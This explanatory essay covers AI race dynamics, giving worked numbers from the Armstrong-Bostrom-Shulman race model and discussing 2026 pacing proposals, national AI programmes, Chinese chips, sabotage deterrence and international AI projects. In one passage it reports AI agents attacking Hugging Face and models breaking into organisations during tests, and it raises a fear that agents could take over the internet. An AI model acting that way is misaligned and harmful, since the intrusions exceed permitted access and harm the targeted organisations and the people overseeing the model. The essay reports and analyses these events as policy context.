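Suppose that two companies have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, each knows both numbers, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The follower can beat that by choosing 0.29, which gives it a score of 0.31 and a 29% chance of a safe victory. If it loses, it gets nothing, so it will certainly do this. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety until the follower can no longer overtake it even by taking no precautions at all. That happens at 0.2, when both have a score of 0.6, and disaster then has a probability of 80%. In general, when everyone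 knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses

s = (leader's capability − follower's capability) / e

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader in the example can afford a safety level of 0.4. With 0.2 it can afford to be completely safe, because the follower would rather see a rival succeed safely than win dangerously.

If nobody knows even their own capability, every team chooses s = μ / (n × e), again up to 1. If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e). Setting μ to 1 gives these probabilities of disaster:

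| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every row, but it can lower the danger when enmity is very low. If e is 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to three cuts the probability of disaster from 39% to 37.5%, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions.

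Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman emphasized a more surprising result, that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that does not know where it stands gains less from cutting corners than one that knows it is just behind. But the last two rows of the table show that once the teams know their own capabilities, telling each other makes no difference when enmity is 1, and makes the race safer when it is 0.5, because a team with a comfortable lead learns that it can slow down.

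Critics have mostly attacked the race model's assumptions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that customers, courts and regulators can all punish a company for an unsafe product, so safety is partly an investment. A bank, for example, won't buy an agent that might empty its accounts. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, doubted that the situation was an arms race, because a developer that loses control of its system suffers along with everyone else. In the model's terms, she was saying that sensible developers should have low enmity.

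The race also happens only once in the model, and the teams choose their safety levels without seeing each other's choices. Real companies train one AI system after another, watch each other's accidents and can change their minds. This seems to be the model's biggest weakness, since it rules out what happened in 2026.

### The race in 2026

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to a report from IFP, a policy institute in Washington. Someone who believed the race model would make this request, because limiting only one company would mostly change who won.

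That month OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, and Google acknowledged in September that Gemini had done the same in May. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that month, Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one reason for slowing down. His other reason was that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet.

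Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so extra time to study them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Neither accepted the whole plan.

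OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later in September and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed pretraining. The race model would leave almost no room for such pauses if enmity were 1 and the companies were as close together as they seem to be. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could therefore be half of a company's lead.

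The pauses may have set the companies back less than this suggests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. A headline in HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* suggests that OpenAI has launched a GPT-6.2 Astra since it shelved 6.1. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders cannot check how long the delay was. Investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster, since Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

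Competitors didn't all stop either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is how a rival would behave under the race model. The autumn suggests that companies will slow down voluntarily for some weeks after a serious scare, but that none has yet slowed down for long enough to lose its place.

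### The two proposals of 30 November

Part 2 of Amodei's essay describes two waiting periods between the end of a model's training and its first use in research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment for each model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for safety and security research. Amodei also proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large advance in ability, which a government agency could extend. He wants people to have time to study each new model before they use it to build the next.

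In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, harshly criticizes the 14 days. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a better figure than 50 for the comparison, and that the driver should stop. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive improvement from a critical level of ability.

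Under the voluntary rule, six waits of 14 days add up to twelve weeks. Under the legal proposal, six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. But the previous model can continue doing research during each wait. If it works half as fast as the new one, each day of waiting delays progress by only half a day. Over six generations, the legal proposal would then delay progress by six to nine months, which is still useful, and the voluntary rule would delay it by about six weeks.

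Beyond waiting, Amodei proposes a law under which government agencies or government-licensed private organisations would test frontier models and audit their developers. If they found an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block training, internal use and commercial release. Outsiders would then have a veto over three of the four steps in the development choice, and only funding would remain entirely private. The voluntary White House accord of September contains no such power. Mowshowitz supports mandatory tests and audits but doubts they will have any force unless the law settles who decides what counts as good enough.

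Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. They propose limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, and raising the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models crossed each threshold of ability. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

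They would measure ability mainly by perplexity, which is another way of stating a model's prediction error:

perplexity = e^L

Here e is about 2.718, and L is the loss from the scaling laws. A perplexity of 7 means roughly that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among seven equally likely ones. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.2. Ten times more compute would lower the loss to 1.921 and the perplexity to 6.8. Perplexity improves steadily where ordinary tests saturate, which makes it attractive for setting thresholds.

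It also has serious drawbacks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its figures from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. If much of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, a model could become far more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed.

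The two essays disagree mainly about who should decide. Amodei wants a law, because he thinks nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Altman and Brockman want common standards but don't say who would verify them, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

They do identify a problem that the race model helps explain. They write that OpenAI has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies are following comparable standards. The teams in the race model can't see each other's precautions either, so each has to assume the others will take as few as suits them. Publishing perplexity doesn't solve this, because it reveals a company's capability but not how careful it has been. Embedded evaluators could reveal both, if the companies gave them the promised access.

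The two essays also suggest that a company's enmity can vary from one rival to another. Altman and Brockman reject the idea that one company should emerge as the sole winner, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to get it. A company that believed this would have low enmity towards other careful developers. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which implies high enmity towards some possible winners. The same company could then be willing to wait for a competitor in San Francisco but not for one in Beijing. Amodei puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at 6 to 12 months at most, so a long enough wait could erase it.

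On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, recursive improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Amodei calls full recursive improvement, with no people involved, dangerous and ill-advised. These positions are compatible if Anthropic intends to automate most of its research and keep people in charge of the rest. But a company with that plan has a strong commercial interest in defining the work people must control as narrowly as it safely can.

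### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, a large company exaggerates the dangers of AI to get rules that it can afford to follow but start-ups can't. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Part 2. He thinks that companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

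Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a Californian law whose main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Start-ups are also among Anthropic's customers, so it would gain little by destroying them. Lawfare notes that he had argued before that rules should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. Part 2 follows the same principle. It also asks Congress to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking government protection would be more likely to ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits.

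This answers the charge about start-ups fairly well, but it is less convincing about companies only a little behind the leaders. If every frontier developer must wait 90 days between generations, the one in front tends to stay in front. Amodei himself argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the race model also, if a law forced the two companies in the earlier example to be completely safe, the one with a capability of 0.8 would win every time.

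But a rule can serve the interests of the company that proposes it and still be a good rule. With an enmity of 0.5 and no law, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so a race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. With a law that guarantees safety, the race is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. The leader gains more, as critics would expect, but both are better off, and so is everyone who would otherwise have suffered the disaster.

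Le Pogam's point about the officials is harder to answer. An agency that can block internal training needs staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies it would regulate. The agency would also learn about the strongest models before the public, perhaps before the rest of the government, and a president might rather use such a model than block it.

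## National programmes

In a national programme, the state itself directs, funds or owns the project to build strong AI. A government that can only block a company's training run still relies on the company to build it. Governments made the first atomic bombs and sent the first people to the Moon, and since 2024 several writers and an official American commission have predicted or called for a similar project for AI.

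### Four degrees of state control

The phrase "national programme" covers arrangements that leave the development choice with quite different people.

- **A state laboratory.** The government owns the computers and pays the researchers. The legislature votes the money, and a president or minister decides when to train a model, what to use it for and whether outsiders ever see it.
- **A merger under state direction.** Companies pool their chips and staff in one project with a head whom the government appoints. Their owners can refuse to join, at least in theory. Once they have joined, the choice belongs to the head and to whoever can dismiss the head.
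- **Part ownership.** The state holds shares in companies that otherwise carry on as before. Managers still decide, unless the shares carry enough votes to overrule them.
- **Steering.** Private companies do the work, and the government influences them with contracts, security rules, licences and export controls. A company decides whether to start, and the state can withhold permission, customers or chips.

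Owning shares in a company may give a government very little control. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had let a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel in return for a single "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. That share cost the government nothing and gives it more control than its stake in Intel does. At Anthropic, a government that bought every share except the founders' special share could still lose an ordinary vote.

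A state can also steer a company without formal power over it. Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, ruled out his return, and reinstated him after 11 days. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". President Trump later said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back.

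Some proposals with "Manhattan Project" in their names would have the government steer private AI companies rather than take them over. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would let the companies keep their owners and laboratories. Private companies with security clearances would do the most dangerous research, and all AI companies under American jurisdiction would have to follow disclosure rules for medium- and high-risk research.

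### Calls for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to react late and then drastically, as they did to Covid in March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national output within weeks. He thought the trigger might be an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or hacked critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading companies.

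He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, or might agree, more or less "voluntarily", to merge into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. The researchers wouldn't necessarily become military employees, but a core team of a few hundred would then move to a secure site.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly the sort of trigger he described, though the target was a company and not critical infrastructure. It was the first real test of his forecast, and the White House responded in September with a voluntary accord, a much milder reaction than he expected. The forecast still has until 2028 to come true.

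The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts most of his premises, including that AI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. Electricity, aerospace and the internet all matter to armies, and private firms run most of all three in America. A commenter on the essay replied that none of those industries has a choke point. An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, and frontier AI similarly needs an enormous cluster of chips and some secret algorithms. This is a good objection as long as strong AI comes from scaling. If someone finds a method that runs on a few hundred graphics cards, the state will have no choke point to control.

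The top recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report that November. It defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

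The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. It also asked the secretary of defence to give AI equipment, such as chips, a "DX rating", the highest priority under a system that requires suppliers to fill government orders before those of ordinary customers. The programme would pay companies to go faster rather than set up a state laboratory, whereas the real Manhattan Project owned its plants.

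The commission gave no specific funding plan, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist objected on the day of publication that the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence". If China is not already racing, an American crash programme could persuade it to start. Two years later, Congress has not created the programme.

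### How large a state training run could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get*, calculated what such a programme might achieve if money and political support were no obstacle. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output in its peak year, and NASA cost 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme. In 2025 terms, these shares come to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho supposed that the government spent the larger sum in each of three years:

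0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

- **0.8** is the share of the money that goes on hardware.
- **3.99** adds up three years of purchases, when each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year (1 + 1.3 + 1.69).
- **2.2 × 10^10** is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys at the price of an H100.
- **8.64 × 10^6** is the number of seconds in a training run of 100 days.
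- **0.4** is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training achieves in practice.
- **2** is the gain from doing the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Another estimate is based on the government pooling the Nvidia chips that American companies would own anyway. This would provide the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^29 operations. The headline estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run known in mid-2025.

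Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Berg and Ho didn't think power would stop it, because energy companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to get the equipment before other buyers. Berg and Ho were less sure about how long the programme would take, because developers make a series of smaller runs to find faults before a very large one, and more money does little to shorten that process. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might both prompt the government to start the programme and cut off its supply of chips.

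Berg and Ho's estimate now needs updating. It assumed three years of spending starting in 2025, but that spending did not begin then, and companies have since passed the budget it assumed. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. That is three times the yearly amount in the estimate.

A government would therefore contribute more by pooling existing chips than by spending money. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would by itself multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five. At the recent growth rate of four times a year, that equals about one year of growth. The state's legal powers might also help data centres get enough electricity. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data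 centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

The main weakness of this idea is a lack of data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens, nearly 600 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. That much text has not been written, so a government could not requisition it as it could power stations. The programme would have to put most of its compute into something else, such as reinforcement learning, for which forecasts are much less reliable.

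### What earlier programmes achieved

The next table compares four state programmes with the companies' investment in 2026. The figures for the Japanese programme and the Strategic Computing Initiative are yearly averages, their total budgets (a little over ¥50 billion and about $1 billion) divided by the number of years, because only averages are available.

| Programme | Period | Yearly cost as a share of national output |
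|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | 0.4% at peak |
| Apollo (all of NASA's budget) | 1961–72 | 0.8% at peak |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–92 | about 0.002% on average |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US | 1983–93 | about 0.002% on average |
| Capital spending of four American companies | 2026 | about 2.3% |

Some of the money in the last row pays for warehouses and foreign data centres, so not all of it goes to American AI. Even half of the total would exceed Apollo's peak.

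The Manhattan Project began slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 in research funding. When British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, the American committee ignored them for months, as Aschenbrenner recounts. The full effort started that December and produced a working bomb in three and a half years. Nobody knew the best way to produce the fissile material, so the army paid for three methods of enriching uranium and for plutonium reactors at the same time. Private companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the plants.

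Apollo was also mainly an engineering problem. Rockets already flew, and everyone would know whether the programme had succeeded. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and the first two astronauts landed there in 1969. By then NASA's budget had been falling for about three years.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closer precedent in subject. The trade ministry and the country's large electronics firms set out to build computers that would reason by following chains of logical rules on many processors at once. They built such machines, but by then ordinary processors had become so fast that hardly anyone wanted specialised ones, and logic programming turned out to be a minor branch of AI. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

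The American military's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an assistant for pilots and the navy a system for managing battles. The plan depended on machine vision and rule-based reasoning maturing on schedule, which they didn't. DARPA quietly gave up on machine intelligence in the late 1980s and moved the money towards fast parallel computers, where the results were better.

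As a share of national output, the two successes cost at least 200 times as much as the two failures, and a small programme can't pay for four methods at once. This makes it harder to conclude from their results that states are good at engineering and bad at AI. The failures do show the risk of choosing a method early and writing it into a ten-year plan. A state that wants strong AI can probably organise scaling quite well, because scaling is a known method that mostly needs more resources. But if scaling were the wrong method, the state would have no special advantage in finding that out, and its officials might admit it later than anyone else.

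### The United States at the end of 2026

American policy now includes many measures with grand names. Only one of them builds anything, and it isn't aimed at AGI.

| Measure | What it does | Does it build anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | joins up government supercomputers and data, and trains models for science | yes, for scientific research |
| Equity stakes (in discussion) | would give the government shares in AI companies | no |
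| White House accord (September 2026) | commits six companies to controls and audits, voluntarily | no |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | coordinates federal policy | no |
| Justice Department task force (November 2026) | coordinates investigations and prosecutions | no |

The Genesis Mission belongs to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories descend from the Manhattan Project. Trump ordered the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories, and to train models and agents that help with research. In October 2025 the department had already announced plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at a laboratory near Chicago. Astra was trained on close to that number, so the government could soon have hardware suitable for a frontier training run. It would still lack staff who know how to carry one out, and thousands of scientists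 will want time on the machine.

In June 2026, Trump said that the US government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been promoting the idea since early 2025. OpenAI would donate shares to start a "Public Wealth Fund" that might pay out gains to citizens. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each company. Anthropic was not in talks, according to a person familiar with the matter. OpenAI's version would share the profits of strong AI, but the company would still decide whether to train a model.

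The Super Intelligence Force is led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026), they report to the president and his chief of staff, and are to coordinate the government's efforts and its contacts with companies, safety advocates and religious organisations. The force has 120 days to deliver a report, which is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. The report could propose a programme to build strong AI, but the announcement does not require one.

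Its name can mislead, because an executive order in September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the US executive branch. For now, the order applies the old legal definition of AI to the new term, so the term covers even spam filters.

The Justice Department's task force has even less to do with building AI. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends priorities for prosecutors and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group.

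Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable. The companies will hire outside auditors of their own choosing and form internal monitoring teams by the end of December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice-president has praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

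Congress would have to fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and whether it would do so has become harder to predict. The midterm elections in November produced Democratic majorities. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration. Sanders's proposal shows that some on the left want more state ownership, but they seem unlikely to give this president a secret laboratory.

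### China

American officials often cite China's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 as evidence of a single national effort. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) contrasts this view with the brutal competition among Chinese AI firms. China does have state-backed institutes that aim to build general intelligence, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has pursued methods other than large language models. But the best-known Chinese models come from companies like DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which compete with one another for customers.

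The state supports these companies with money and policy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the free release of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. It also finds that much of the models' apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. The committee has an interest in the first conclusion because it wants Congress to fund an American alternative. If the second conclusion is right, the Chinese effort depends on the American one and would struggle to overtake it.

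The Chinese state does build things directly, mainly chips and the machines that make them. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into the industry. *Socialist Planning Beat the Tech Blockade* (Wilson, 2026) is an admiring account that takes its facts largely from Reuters and the Financial Times. It describes a laboratory in Shenzhen that has built a prototype of the machine needed for the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. The prototype produces the right kind of light but has not yet made a working chip. The government wants it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

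Until then China has to use weaker hardware. Heffernan reports that Huawei's best AI chip is about half as powerful as an H100 and that Nvidia's newer B300 has about seven times its raw speed. He also cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips China's main foundry makes at this level of technology work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. But China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as America in 2025, so it can power many inefficient chips.

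Beijing has told new data centres that receive any state money to use only domestic AI chips. This helps Huawei, but it makes training more expensive for the companies the state wants to succeed. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably buy the best chips it could get, so Beijing seems to care more about independence than speed, at least for now.

The United States uses export controls to steer China's AI development. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) attributes most of the gap in computing power between the two countries to these controls, but also describes how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice in November. Rhodium Group's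 *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) presents a choice between bargaining the controls away and enforcing them strictly, but describes a course between the two as more likely.

### Security, accountability and speed

Supporters of a national programme usually begin with the threat of espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Whoever steals a trained model's parameters gets the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private firm can protect itself from a determined state, because this would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, armed protection for data centres and limits on researchers' freedom to leave.

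The Manhattan Project leaked despite state security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. State security would probably make theft from an AI programme slower and rarer, which matters a lot if the programme's lead is only a few months. It would also exclude many good people, since a large share of America's AI researchers were born abroad and would have trouble getting clearances.

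Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that it would be absurd for a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. He would rather trust courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. But he admits in a footnote that neither Congress nor even the vice-president knew about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials next time.

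Confirmation would help with choosing people but would not reduce the concentration of power. Today a president who wants to use a frontier model has to deal with a company that can refuse. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without certain safeguards, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic lost a customer but kept the safeguards. In a state laboratory, the same people would have been government employees or contractors, and their only way to refuse would have been to resign.

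Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of these forms of control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both are based on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that people find out which ideas work through competition. If the government co-owned the companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

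The Fifth Generation project is good evidence for his view, and so is the speed of private building. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very impressive. His alternatives are less convincing as an answer to Aschenbrenner, because neither a tax nor a general rule stops a foreign intelligence service. Part ownership would also create a conflict of interest, even if officials chose brilliantly, because a government that profits from OpenAI would be writing the safety rules for OpenAI and its competitors.

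A merger might at least stop American companies from racing one another. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster from 72% to 56% when enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into one between two hostile states, enmity could rise to 1 and the risk to 67%, undoing most of the benefit. The model is very simple, so only the direction of these changes deserves much weight.

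### Would rivals sabotage it?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state openly sought AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals would expect either to fall under that state's power or to suffer when it lost control of its own system, and they could not accept either outcome. They might begin by spying, then corrupt training runs through hacking, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

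The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think the great powers are already in this situation, and that a Manhattan-style programme would be a dangerous way to test it, because satellites would spot a giant computing site in the desert. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable, for instance by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

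The argument depends on some quantities that a rival would have to guess. Let p be the chance that the project will soon give its owner dominance, q the chance that sabotage prevents this, L the rival's loss if it isn't prevented, and C the expected cost of retaliation. The rival gains from an attack when

p × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 10 and sabotage works half the time. A rival that puts p at 30% gets 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than C, so it attacks, while one that puts p at 10% gets only 5 and waits. This kind of deterrence therefore works only against leaders who already believe superintelligence is close, and it is far from obvious that the leaders in Beijing do.

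Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Mutual destruction deters because each side can strike back, and neither has to act unless the other attacks. Under the new doctrine, a state has to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that may be years from success or may never succeed. This is more like bombing another country's nuclear reactor, which states have occasionally done, than the Cold War standoff.

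The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has pointed out that it is hard for a state to see what the other side is doing. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not a better algorithm or whether the building is running a chatbot or automating AI research. A state could therefore miss the project that mattered or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks has defended the idea against such objections, and he has a point that an uncertain threat can still deter, but the uncertainty also makes mistakes more likely.

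The project's owner can also lower q by spreading training over many sites, some of them underground, and keeping copies of the parameters elsewhere. An attack on a power station would then delay the project by some months. Sabotage can delay the creation of a model, but once the model exists, saboteurs have to reach every copy of it.

If the argument is right, it seems to apply to companies as well as governments. American companies are already openly trying to automate AI research, and Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not get there first. A rival that feared American superintelligence would have much the same reason to attack a company's data centre as a federal one. A state programme might still look more threatening because it would answer directly to the commander of the armed forces. By December 2026 no state was publicly known to have wrecked a rival's frontier training run,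 which suggests that leaders still put p low or C high. This is weak evidence, because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons and a careful saboteur would try to make an attack look like an ordinary failure.

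## Joint international projects and agreements not to build

States that fear one another's AI programmes could build strong AI together instead of sabotaging each other, or they could agree that nobody will build it for now. In both cases, several governments would decide together whether to build it, and each would give up some freedom to act alone.

In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues propose a European research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), propose an organisation that would be the world's only legal developer of advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a shared enterprise based on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network.

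| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and European Economic Area countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | any state that signs the treaty | nine founding countries; others can buy in |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years, mainly from the EU, member countries and companies | from member states, with no stated budget | members buy shares |
| Votes | a board of member countries has final control | no stated rule | in proportion to shares |
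| Computers | presumably in Europe | one isolated site in a neutral country such as Singapore | half in the US, half in other founding countries |
| Ban on members' own training | none | above 10^24 operations | above 10^27 operations without permission |

### A laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN's members share machines that few of them could afford alone, and they remain free to do physics at home. The AI centre would work in much the same way. Programme directors would fund outside researchers, and in-house teams would do the work that needs tight security. Members and their companies could still train their own models, so the centre would be one more developer in the race.

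The centre's budget is €10–12 billion a year, less than Anthropic alone now spends on computing. Petropoulos and colleagues answer that DeepSeek did well with modest resources, so the richest developer will not necessarily win. Their point is fair for new methods, but it gives little reason to expect the centre to lead in scaling.

At CERN each member state has one vote, whatever it pays. If the AI centre copied this rule and all 33 eligible countries joined, any 17 could approve a training run. Germany would have the same say as Malta, and it might accept that less readily for strong AI than for a particle accelerator.

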